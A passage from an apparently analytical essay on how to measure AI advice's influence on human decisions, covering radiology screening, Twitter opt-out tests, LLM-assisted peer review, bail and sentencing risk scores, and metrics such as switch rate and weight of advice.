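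Ciurescu and colleagues also object that radiologists who opted into AI may differ from those who did not. This is a good objection to PRAIM's raw counts but a weaker one to the weighted estimate, which balances the reader sets. The choice of films is therefore a bigger concern than the choice of radiologists.

Both studies measure the effect of a whole workflow. MASAI's gain in sensitivity combines the effects of triage, of losing a second reader on many examinations and of seeing the AI's output. PRAIM's estimate includes any difference between the two viewers and any effect of how radiologists used the time they saved on examinations tagged normal. They read those in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. A screening programme deciding whether to buy the software needs to know this combined effect. Neither comparison shows how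 strongly a recommendation influences an individual radiologist's decision, or how often she would follow a wrong one.

### Testing the adjustments against experiments

Researchers can test matching and weighting against an experiment on the same population. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, ran four such tests on Twitter, each with millions of users. The tests covered personalized push notifications, personalized emails, the algorithmic timeline and a filter that hid low-quality notifications. Twitter had withheld each feature from a randomly chosen control group. Users in the treatment group had it by default but could opt out, and between 1% and 10% did.

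The benchmark is the difference between the two randomly assigned groups, corrected for the people who opted out. If the treatment group spends an average of 0.9 minutes longer on the site than the control group, and 90% of its members kept the feature, the average effect on those who kept it is 0.9 minutes / 0.9 = 1 minute. This assumes that being offered the feature had no effect on those who opted out.

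To imitate an observational study, Milli and colleagues then set aside the control group and compared users who kept the feature with users who opted out. They used four estimators:

- the raw difference between the two averages;
- exact matching on three characteristics, such as whether the user had a profile picture;
- a regression on 12 characteristics, including the age of the account and the number of followers, to predict what users would have done without the feature;
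- inverse probability weighting on the same 12 characteristics.

For the notifications, the emails and the timeline, all four observational estimators indicated that personalization decreased the time people spent on Twitter, while the experiments showed an increase. For the filter, the estimators got the direction right but overstated the reduction in how often users blocked strangers by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

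The weighting passed the usual check by bringing the two groups close together on almost all of the 12 characteristics, so an analyst without the experiment would have had little reason to doubt the result. Milli and colleagues suggest that people who opted out may have been heavy users anyway, or may have been the minority who enjoyed the site more without personalization. They call the difficulty a "Catch-22". Platforms give users a choice because nobody can model their preferences well, but adjusting for that choice requires such a model. The same problem arises when a clinician opens an AI when she expects it to help, because her reason for using it is related to its effect.

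Twitter is a harder case than PRAIM in some respects. The people who opted out were a small and unusual minority, whereas many of the German radiologists worked both with and without AI. Notifications also differ from advice on a decision. We therefore can't use the size of the errors on Twitter to estimate the size of any error in PRAIM, but the tests show that even the direction of an estimated effect can be wrong despite a large sample and well-balanced records.

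### Peer reviews written with language models

Comparisons in scientific peer review have similar problems, and analysts often also have to guess who used AI. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They classed a text as assisted by a large language model (LLM) if its word frequencies suggested that an LLM had produced more than 15% of it.

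At one of the conferences, LLM-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, on a scale of 1 to 10, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The researchers say the 0.38-point difference between these gaps can't be read as favouritism towards LLM-assisted papers, because the groups may contain different kinds of papers. When they compared reviews of the same paper, the difference shrank to 0.10. They conclude that LLM-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that LLM-assisted papers are more often weak.

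Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Sharma and colleagues treat the remaining gap, 0.24 points for human-written papers, as the effect of LLM assistance. The gap could equally arise because lenient reviewers, or hurried ones who don't look for faults, are more likely to use an LLM.

The decision can also come before the use of AI. Given the same reviewer scores, the senior researchers who make the final recommendations accepted papers more often when their write-up was LLM-assisted. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these researchers may use an LLM to write up acceptances, which are mostly summary, and write rejections themselves. If so, adjusting for the quality of the paper would not solve the problem. The researchers are unlikely to have simply deferred to the LLM, because when Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 230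 of the papers from their reviews, it accepted only 19%, compared with the 47% that were actually accepted. Sharma and colleagues call for user studies to settle the matter, and *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) likewise warns that its correlations do not establish causation and that controlled studies are necessary.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran an experiment at ICML, another of the three conferences. They randomly assigned reviewers either to a ban on LLMs or to a policy that allowed LLMs for understanding papers and polishing text. All of these reviewers were willing to work under either policy. Across 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on a scale of 1 to 6 (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071).

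That is the effect of the policy, not of using an LLM, because many reviewers ignored the rules. A detector of AI-generated text classed 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written and 35% under the permissive policy, so the policy may have changed the behaviour of only about one reviewer in eight. Dividing by that fraction, as in the Twitter correction, means the effect among those reviewers could be as large as about half a point in either direction. In a survey of the conference's reviewers, however, 22.5% of those under the ban and 91.5% of those under the permissive policy said they had used an LLM. If that gap is right, the range shrinks to about 0.1 points in either direction. So even with randomization, Kim and colleagues need a good record of who used an LLM to measure the effect of using one.

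### The case for observational comparisons

Defenders of studies like PRAIM cite their scale and realism. Eisemann and colleagues included every radiologist and every eligible woman at 12 sites, with mammography machines from five manufacturers, and let Vara update its software during the study as it would in ordinary use. MASAI tested one system in one national programme. Experiments can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure, and some people refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI.

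A large sample helps when the outcome is rare, as cancer is in screening, and when researchers want to check whether results hold across groups of patients. But it does not reduce bias, as the Twitter tests illustrate.

The better defence is that analysts can adjust for people's reasons for using AI if those reasons were recorded. In PRAIM, the tag was a major reason for choosing one viewer over the other, and Vara's software had computed and stored it for every examination, including those read without AI. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that observational studies of medical treatments have sometimes agreed closely with randomized trials, while those of job training and online advertising have been less reliable. One plausible explanation is that doctors write down many of their reasons for choosing a treatment, while Twitter had no record of why users changed their settings.

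An organisation that can't run an experiment can make a comparison more reliable by collecting the right data in advance. It should store the AI's output for every case, whether or not anyone opens it, and record when each user first saw any part of it. It should also record who made the decision, how long their queue was and, if users will accept an extra click, how difficult the case looked to them before they opened the tool. It should also ask users why they open the AI, since PRAIM's researchers learned about the switching between viewers by talking to radiologists.

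## Natural experiments and models of the missing decision

In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control, such as a new law or a software fault, determines which cases come with a recommendation or what the AI recommends. If that event is unrelated to how people would have decided the cases anyway, it works almost like random assignment. Without such an event, an analyst can build a statistical model that uses unaided decisions on other cases to predict what people would have decided without a recommendation.

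### Tools that arrive on a date or in stages

Many tools are introduced on a fixed date, so researchers can use decisions from before that date to estimate what people would have decided afterwards without the tool. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compares defendants booked just before and just after a large Texas county suddenly changed its policy on risk scores. The comparison assumes that nothing else relevant changed at the same time.

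That assumption often fails because tools are usually introduced as part of a wider reform. Ben-Michael and colleagues list four earlier studies of reforms that included the Public Safety Assessment, the tool from their Dane County trial. Two found that the share of people released on a promise to return rose, by 20 percentage points in one and 11 in the other, without any corresponding change in missed court dates. A third found that missed court dates fell from 30% to 24%. The fourth found that the rise in such releases was temporary and that missed court dates eventually increased. Before-and-after figures can't show whether these results differ because the courts responded differently to the tool or because the rest of each reform differed.

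A comparison group helps separate the AI's effect from other changes over the same period. Suppose the recall rate rises from 10% to 12% at a hospital that installs an AI, and from 8% to 9% at one that doesn't. The difference-in-differences estimate of the AI's effect is 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point. This assumes that the two hospitals' recall rates would have changed by the same amount if neither had installed the AI.

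*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this method to study bail decisions in Kentucky. Court officers there phoned judges with the facts of each case, which could include a risk rating of low, moderate or high from a 12-question checklist. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, who serve as the comparison group. Because the checklist did not change and judges could already hear its ratings, Albright could study the effect of adding a recommendation.

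Before the law, judges waived money bail for 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright estimates from about 131,000 cases that the law raised this rate by 15 percentage points, while the rate for high-risk defendants barely changed.

However, recommendations were only one part of the law, which ran to about 150 pages. It also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright excluded those offences. A harder problem is that the law made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 15 points could come from judges who had never asked for it before. To check, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all, because judges could easily see that they were low-risk without a checklist. The rate rose by about 15 points for them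 too, from 66%.

That is fairly convincing evidence that the recommendation influenced judges' decisions, although less than three months of data from before the law is not much for checking that the groups had been following parallel trends. The reason for the influence is less clear. Albright attributes it to judges expecting less blame for a release that the legislature had recommended. But judges who departed from the recommendation also had to give a reason, even if "flight risk" was enough, and some may have deferred to the law. The same advice from a software company might have had much less influence.

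Changing the decision also doesn't guarantee a change in what happens to people. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration rates. One possible reason in Kentucky is that some people who no longer had to pay bail could have paid it.

If an organisation introduces a tool in stages, the sites still waiting for it can serve as the comparison group. This works if the order of the sites is unrelated to how their decisions were already changing. The comparison can mislead if managers start with the sites that are struggling most. It can also mislead if analysts compare later sites with ones that already have the tool. Suppose an AI raises recall rates by 2 points at first and by 4 points after a year, as staff come to rely on it. If a second hospital installs it a year after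 the first, both hospitals' recall rates then rise by 2 points, so the estimated effect is zero even though the AI influenced decisions at both.

Virginia introduced a sentencing risk score in stages, with a pilot in six judicial circuits before the statewide launch in July 2002. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) chose not to use the staged rollout because the pilot used a meaningfully different tool. They relied instead on the statewide launch and on a threshold in the score.

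### Score thresholds

Tools that turn a score into a recommendation use a threshold. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below it, which should be nearly alike apart from the recommendation. The design assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold and that nobody adjusts scores to move a case to the preferred side.

In Kentucky, the threshold lay between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, judges waived money bail 12.7 percentage points more often just below the threshold than just above it. But the risk label also changed there, from "moderate" to "high", and about 60% of defendants just above the threshold had a prior felony conviction, compared with 40% just below. Even before the law, when neither group had a recommendation, the gap in waivers was 6.5 percentage points. Albright subtracts this earlier gap to estimate an effect of 6.2 percentage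 points, about 40% of the 16% rate for defendants with a score of 14.

This estimate may still be too high, because some judges had not asked for the risk level before the law. We can estimate how common they were from the threshold between "low" and "moderate", where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges used the level in about 7.9 / 9.9 = 80% of cases before it became compulsory. If the "high" label has an effect of L, the gap before the law therefore included only 0.8L, and subtracting that gap makes the estimate 0.2L too high. L can be at most 6.5 / 0.8 = 8.1 points, so the excess is at most 1.6 points and the recommendation's effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

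The range is too narrow because it was calculated as if the 80% were exact. The 2-point increase behind that figure was not statistically significant. Albright's other method also gives a larger effect, 10.1 points, for defendants with a score of exactly 13. The effect near the threshold is probably real, but its size is rather uncertain.

Without an earlier period for comparison, a threshold has the more basic limitation that it cannot show the unaided decision, D(0). It shows only how decisions differ between two recommendations, or between a recommendation and none, among people who all use the tool.

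Virginia's tool scored people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences, and the sentencing worksheet recommended an alternative to jail or prison for those who scored below a cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and received sentences about 23% shorter. They found no jump in age, race, criminal record or guideline sentence at the cutoff, and so no sign that officials had manipulated the scores.

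Incarceration did not fall when the tool arrived, though that result might lead one to expect it to. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for the tool with those who were not, over the two years before and after its launch. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published paper reports an estimated increase in the incarceration rate of 1.0 percentage point (standard error 0.9), from a starting rate of about 79%.

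Both results can be right. Suppose judges would have incarcerated 80% of defendants on either side of the cutoff without the tool:

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cutoff, alternative recommended | 80% | 77% | −3 points |
| Above the cutoff, nothing recommended | 80% | 83% | +3 points |
| Average, if the groups are equally large | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The gap at the cutoff is 6 points and the average change is zero. The same gap would appear if the tool had lowered the first rate to 74% and left the second at 80%, or if it had left the first at 80% and raised the second to 86%. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges responded as much to the absence of the recommendation as to its presence. This is plausible, though the estimate of the gap covers only people near the cutoff, while the estimate of the average change covers everyone eligible.

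Virginia used a separate tool for sex offenders, and the two methods gave opposite results for it. Its recommendations could only lengthen sentences, by raising the top of the suggested range for people with higher scores. People scoring just above the first cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it. But after Virginia introduced the tool, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score would give them some protection if they were lenient and the person reoffended.

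Among the drug, theft and fraud offenders, the average change of zero hides some influence, as the steady bail rate did in Dane County. The appendix reports that the relationship between sentence length and a defendant's predicted risk became about 29% steeper after the tool was introduced, so sentences moved towards the scores even though the incarceration rate did not change.

The Virginia estimates don't isolate the tool's effect on judges and are best read as its influence on a court system in which several people shape each sentence. Almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while negotiating them. About 30% of the defendants who appeared eligible never received a score, partly because officials seem to have skipped it when the two sides had already agreed on a sentence.

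### Faults that display the wrong score

A software fault can make a tool display incorrect scores. If an analyst can recompute the correct scores later, she can compare cases that have the same correct score but different displayed scores. A difference in the decisions then shows the influence of the displayed score. This comparison is valid only if which cases the fault affected was unrelated to anything else that influenced the decisions.

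It is easiest to believe that mistakes in recommendations are unrelated to other influences on the decision when the mistakes are haphazard. Albright describes an earlier study of this kind by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used errors in calculating sentencing guidelines and found that recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the sentences. Software faults tend to be more systematic. If a program misreads people's past addresses, for example, its errors will be concentrated among people who move often, and moving often may itself worry the person making the decision.

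The best-known example with a predictive tool comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners at a child-abuse hotline decide which reports the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows them a risk score for each report, and for a time a glitch made it show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score shown was wrong. In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) call decisions that depart from a wrong score "corrective overrides".

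This doesn't by itself show whether the scores influenced anyone, though it is encouraging for anyone who wants humans to catch a tool's errors. A screener who never looks at the score might still make decisions that match what the correct score would suggest in 70% of calls. When a fault reversed the suggestion, her decisions would match the displayed suggestion in only 30% of calls. She would seem excellent at spotting errors even though the tool had no influence on her. Comparing calls with the same correct score avoids this mistake, because her decisions would be the same whatever the screen showed.

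De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that screeners changed their behaviour when the county introduced the tool. This is separate evidence that the tool had some influence, because it relies on the before-and-after assumption rather than on the glitch. Together, the two findings suggest that screeners used the scores without following them blindly.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) used the same glitch to compare screeners. Among reports with the same characteristics and the same displayed score, senior screeners accepted more than junior and temporary staff did. This doesn't show whether the score influenced senior staff more or less, because they may have accepted more reports before the tool existed. To compare the score's influence on each group, an analyst has to measure how much the group's decisions change when the displayed score changes.

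Even when a fault produces wrong scores at random, researchers can use it to measure only how people respond to a wrong score when they can also see the rest of the file. A screener may ignore a low score when a report is alarming but rely heavily on the score when the report is ambiguous. Her response also depends on whether she knows about the fault, because people who discover that some scores are wrong may stop trusting the correct ones.

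### Cases assigned to judges by chance

Research on algorithms in court often uses another natural experiment that is easy to confuse with these. Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge gets a comparable mix of defendants. If one judge releases more people than another, the difference comes from the judges rather than their cases.

Comparing judges who see similar defendants helps with the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are visible only for some decisions. For example, behaviour on release can be observed only for defendants who are released. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court or commit a crime. A stricter judge releases 70 of a comparable 100, and 10 of them do. If the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge released, the 20 additional people released account for the 8 additional failures,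 a rate of 40%. Analysts can use such estimates to assess whether the strict judge was right to detain such defendants, or whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it.

But chance here determines which judge decides the case, not whether that judge sees a recommendation. If both judges see the algorithm's advice, there are no unaided decisions for comparison, so the advice's influence cannot be measured. Random assignment of judges would measure influence only if some judges had the tool, others did not, and the two groups were otherwise alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues also point out that such studies assume judges differ consistently in strictness, an assumption their own trial does not need. In the example, the 40% figure would be wrong if the strict judge released some people whom the lenient one would have detained.

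### Predicting the unaided decision with a model

Tejeda and colleagues take a different approach to the concurrent workflow. They have each person answer some items without the AI, then use those answers to predict how the person would have answered the other items alone.

Their task was to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as cat, oven and bicycle. The first part of the model estimates the chance, p, that a particular person gets a particular image right without help:

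log(p / (1 − p)) = discrimination × ability − difficulty

The model assigns each person an ability and each image a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the image separates able people from less able ones. Every image appears with the AI's answer for some participants and without it for others, so the model can estimate p for a person who saw that image only with the AI's answer.

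The second part explains the answers that people give with the AI. It assumes that they keep their own answer if it matches the AI's and otherwise switch with probability s, the switch rate. When the AI is right, a person can end up right either by knowing the answer or by not knowing it and switching:

observed accuracy = p + (1 − p)s

Suppose the model predicts that people would get 60% of a set of images right alone, and they get 84% right when the AI is correct. If s is the share of their wrong answers that people replace with the AI's answer, then 0.84 = 0.6 + 0.4s, so s = 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6, or 60%.

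The result is quite sensitive to p. If people would have got 70% right alone, the same 84% implies a switch rate of 0.14 / 0.3, or about 47%. But the estimate of p is perhaps more likely to be too high than too low. If people look less carefully when they know that an AI is helping, the answer they form before taking its advice might be right only half the time, which would make the switch rate 0.34 / 0.5 = 68%. The unaided trials can't show this drop in accuracy, because people had no AI to rely on in them.

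When the AI is wrong, the model must also assume that people's own errors are spread evenly over the 15 wrong categories. With p = 0.6, a person would choose the AI's wrong answer by coincidence 0.4 / 15 = 2.7% of the time. If people and the AI tend to confuse the same animals, such coincidences are more common, and the model will count some of them as influence. In a yes-or-no task there is only one wrong answer, so a person with the same p would choose it by coincidence 40% of the time.

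Tejeda and colleagues tested the model in two experiments with people recruited online. In the first, 60 participants classified 256 images each, 192 with the AI's answer on screen and 64 without it. In the second, 75 participants classified 192 images each in a sequential workflow, so the researchers could count switches directly. Each participant worked with one of three AIs: one less accurate than people on average, one about as accurate, and one more accurate.

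The switch rates that the model inferred in the first experiment followed the same pattern as those observed in the second. People were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they switched more often with the more accurate AIs. Final accuracy was similar, at 57%, 62% and 68% with the three AIs in the first experiment and 56%, 61% and 65% in the second.

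The researchers describe this match as qualitative and acknowledge some differences in the numbers. It is a reasonable but not strict check on the model, because the two experiments involved different people and workflows. If committing to an answer first makes people more stubborn, the two sets of switch rates should differ, and a perfect match would suggest an error. Participants also learned the correct answer after every image, which few radiologists or judges do. This may have made their use of the AI more orderly and easier to model.

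The method needs some decisions made without the AI, so it doesn't work where the AI is always on. A quarter of the trials in the first experiment were unaided, and without them p and s would be as hard to tell apart as they are in a hospital's agreement rate. A hospital could fit the model to readings from before it installed the AI, but it would then have to assume that its staff and patients had not changed in any way the model doesn't account for.

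Later models relax some of these assumptions but still need unaided decisions. In *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024), people predict whether patients have diabetes. The model first learns from unaided decisions how much weight people give to each fact about a patient, then estimates how the AI's advice shifts those weights. The advice can move people towards or away from the AI's answer, whereas Tejeda and colleagues rule out movement away from it. *Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) divides people into several types, each with its own way of using the advice, instead of describing one average user.

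Both papers report that their models predict people's AI-aided decisions better than earlier models did. That is useful for designing advice, but a model can predict aided decisions well and still be wrong about unaided ones, because very different switch rates can produce the same agreement rate. Testing a model on unaided decisions it has not seen is more informative. Tejeda and colleagues held back some of their unaided trials for this purpose. Their model reproduced the main patterns in those trials but somewhat underestimated how much the AI improved people's accuracy.

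## Asking for an answer before showing the recommendation

The most direct way to learn what a person would decide without an AI's recommendation is to ask her before she sees it, as in the sequential workflow. Researchers then have the unaided decision, D(0), for each case without relying on a chance event or a statistical model.

Psychologists developed this procedure to study how people use each other's advice. They call it the judge-advisor system, because a "judge" makes the decision and an "advisor" can only offer an opinion. Many studies now put an AI in the advisor's role. One of them, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), cites a 2001 paper by Sniezek and Van Swol for the method.

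*More Isn't Always Better* uses a typical version of this method. Participants read a short profile with details such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. They predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year and rate their confidence. They then see an AI's prediction with a brief explanation, and have to pick out the details the explanation highlighted to show that they have read it. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again. Each participant does this for 50 profiles.

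### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moved towards the advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the AI's. A negative weight means she moved away from the advice.

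The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the pathologist says 40%, the AI's estimate is 42% and she ends on 45%, the weight is 5 / 2 = 2.5. Her estimate moved half as far as before, but the weight is five times as large. She probably just looked again or rounded differently. If the AI's estimate is exactly 40%, the formula divides by zero.

Replacing weights above 1 with 1 and negative weights with 0 can make advice seem influential when it had no effect. Suppose the pathologist ignores advice that is 2 points from her first estimate, and her second estimate is equally likely to be 2 points higher or 2 points lower than her first. Her weights are then 1 and −1, which correctly average to zero. Replacing the −1 with 0 raises the average to 0.5, as if the advice had moved her halfway.

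A safer measure is the total movement towards the advice over all cases divided by the total distance, because cases with almost no room to move then count for very little. For the two images above, this gives (10 + 5) / (20 + 2) = 0.68, whereas the average of the two weights is 1.5.

Even a well-behaved weight only measures the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves, so it can be large when the decision hardly changes. A weight of 0.8 on advice 5 points away moves the estimate by 4 points, while a weight of 0.3 on advice 40 points away moves it by 12. The weight also tends to vary with the distance. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, although clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed at first. An AI whose advice is mostly close to users' first answers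 may therefore have a higher weight than one that changes their answers more.

### Switch rates and appropriate reliance

When answers fall into categories, such as recall or no recall, the basic measure is the switch rate, which is how often people change to the AI's answer when their first answer differed from it. Recording the first answer lets researchers count this directly. Definitions vary, and Raees and Papangelis describe a "switch fraction" that counts changes as a share of all decisions, which gives much smaller numbers.

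The switch rate doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones. Two further measures do, if the correct answers are known. Raees and Papangelis trace both to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI's advice is right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI's advice is wrong.

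Suppose the radiologist in the invented ten-mammogram example, whose switch rate was 60%, had recorded her own decisions first. In cases 2 and 10 she was wrong and the AI was right, and she switched to the AI's answer only in case 2, so her relative AI reliance is 50%. In cases 1, 3 and 9 she was right and the AI was wrong, and she kept her own answer only in case 9, so her relative self-reliance is 33%.

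Neither measure includes case 4, where she and the AI both favoured recall but she then decided against it. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) covers such cases by tabulating all eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers.

The results for participants with a single AI adviser in *More Isn't Always Better* illustrate how much information a first answer adds to an agreement rate. The tasks were to predict income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone would want a second date.

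| Task | Final agreement with the AI | Switch rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 86% | 54% | 59% | 49% |
| Reoffending | 80% | 33% | 36% | 73% |
| Dating | 82% | 43% | 42% | 56% |

Agreement differs by only 6 percentage points across the three tasks, but the switch rate differs by 21. If nobody moved away from an answer that already matched the AI's, these figures imply that people would have agreed with the AI about 70% of the time in each task without seeing its recommendation, so the recommendation did not cause most of the agreement.

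Participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong in every task, and the tasks differed mainly in how willing participants were to switch at all. On income, they switched to right advice 59% of the time and to wrong advice 51% of the time (100% minus 49%). On reoffending the figures were 36% and 27%, and on dating 42% and 44%. Reading the last two columns separately hides this, because participants then seem good at using correct advice on income and good at resisting wrong advice on reoffending. With 26 to 30 participants per task, the gaps between right and wrong advice could be due to chance.

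### Commitment to a first answer

The main objection to the sequential workflow is that recording a first answer changes how a person makes the next one. She may not want to reverse herself or bother to reopen a finished case. She may also have studied the case harder because she had to answer alone, which would give her better grounds for rejecting the advice. For any of these reasons, her final answer may differ from the D(1) she would have given in a concurrent workflow.

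Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists used a one-step workflow, in which they saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight used a two-step workflow, in which they completed their diagnoses before seeing the AI's output and could then revise them.

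When the AI flagged a finding, one-step readers marked it as present 71% of the time and two-step readers 65% of the time (standard error 3 points each; one-sided p = 0.07 for the difference). The two-step readers revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments. They had initially disagreed with the AI in about 1,250 judgments and revised 65 of those towards its answer, a switch rate of about 5%.

In 47 of the revisions, a two-step reader added a finding that the AI had flagged. The AI flagged 11% of findings, so the eight readers made about 1,160 judgments on flagged findings. The revisions therefore raised their acceptance of these findings by about 4 points, from 61% to 65%. If the one-step readers would also have accepted 61% unaided, seeing the AI's recommendations immediately raised their acceptance by 10 points. In that case, an organisation that used the two-step result to predict the AI's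 influence in a one-step workflow would have underestimated it by more than half.

Most of this doesn't show in the overall agreement rates, which were 91% for one-step readers and 89% for two-step readers. Every answer on the form started at "no", so a reader who clicked nothing would also have agreed with the AI on 89% of findings.

Fogliato and colleagues also compared findings on either side of the 60% threshold, much as Albright did with defendants' risk scores. Readers could see the confidence score for every finding, but only those at or above the threshold had a flag. At the threshold, the chance that readers marked a finding as present jumped by 24 percentage points in the one-step workflow and by 11 percentage points in the two-step workflow.

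The jump of 0.11 is surprisingly large for readers who first answered without seeing any flags and rarely revised their answers. Unless their few revisions clustered near the threshold, part of the jump must have existed before they saw the AI's output, perhaps because the findings just above the threshold happened to be easier to see. Both groups examined the same X-rays, so subtracting one group's jump from the other's removes this problem. The remaining difference of 0.13 is a better estimate of how much more the flags influenced readers who saw them from the start.

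The difference between the workflows came almost entirely from non-critical findings. One-step readers accepted 76% of the flags on these, and two-step readers accepted 65%. For critical findings, which needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into critical findings and so paid less attention to the flags.

The study was small enough that a few unusual readers could have produced much of the difference. The researchers balanced the two groups on experience and on previous work labelling images for AI, but they do not report assigning people at random. The task may also partly explain the low switch rate, because readers had to go back through a form with 33 findings and the dogs' treatment did not depend on the answer. The AI was an image classifier that gave scores without reasons, whereas participants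 in *More Isn't Always Better*, who switched in 33% to 54% of disagreements, received explanations written by a language model. The 5% switch rate is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to AI advice in general.

### Newer comparisons of the two workflows

Later findings differ on how much the order matters. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues compared one-step and two-step workflows and found no evidence that answering first reduces overreliance on wrong advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reviews earlier studies and describes the workflow's effect as not entirely clear.

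In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge defendants from witness testimony. On the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Among participants who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right at first, but only 43% were right once they had seen it and could confirm or modify it. Among those who saw the assessment first, 34% were right at that same step.

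Agudo and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so the 66% accuracy can serve as the unaided baseline for both. The wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 23 points when people answered before seeing it and 32 points when they saw it first. Answering first may have reduced the effect of the advice, but the 9-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

The switch rate would also miss most of the damage in this experiment, because it counts only complete switches to the AI's answer. Participants could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt, while the AI's assessment was always high or low. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's wrong answer, and 32 chose "medium".

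In medical studies, doctors have often been more accurate when they saw the AI's recommendation before giving their own answer. In one of two experiments by Cabitza and colleagues, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw its diagnosis first were right in 82% to 83% of cases, depending on their experience and on whether they had also seen an explanation. Those who answered first were right in 63% to 69% of their final diagnoses.

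Reluctance to revise could explain why the second group gained so little, but not why the first group did so well. Someone who copied every diagnosis from the AI would have scored 70%. To reach 82%, the readers must have been right in at least 40% of the cases where the AI was wrong, even if they accepted all its correct advice. That is a high rate for a group that included novices, since novices in the other group got only 45% of all cases right unaided. The groups may have differed in something other than the order.

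In the other experiment, 12 radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For half the scans, a heat map showed which parts of the image had mattered most to the AI's diagnosis.

| | Radiologist answers first | AI's diagnosis shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 84% and 85% | 81% and 85% |
| Diagnosis with heat map | 73% and 80% | 83% and 86% |

In each pair, the first figure is the accuracy of the less specialized radiologists and the second that of the more specialized ones. Answering first was associated with worse results only when the radiologists saw heat maps. None of the differences between individual cells was statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that the choice of workflow could change what designers conclude about the heat maps. Designers would probably drop the heat maps after testing them in a sequential workflow, while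 a test in a concurrent workflow would suggest that the heat maps were harmless or slightly helpful. Spillner and colleagues similarly found that the effect of explanations on people's reported trust depended on the workflow and on their knowledge of the subject.

The sequential workflow can also change the advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) divided 70 physicians among sessions and randomized the order of work by session. Physicians used a customized version of GPT-4 either before or after working through difficult cases themselves. Scores averaged 85% when the AI came first and 82% when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

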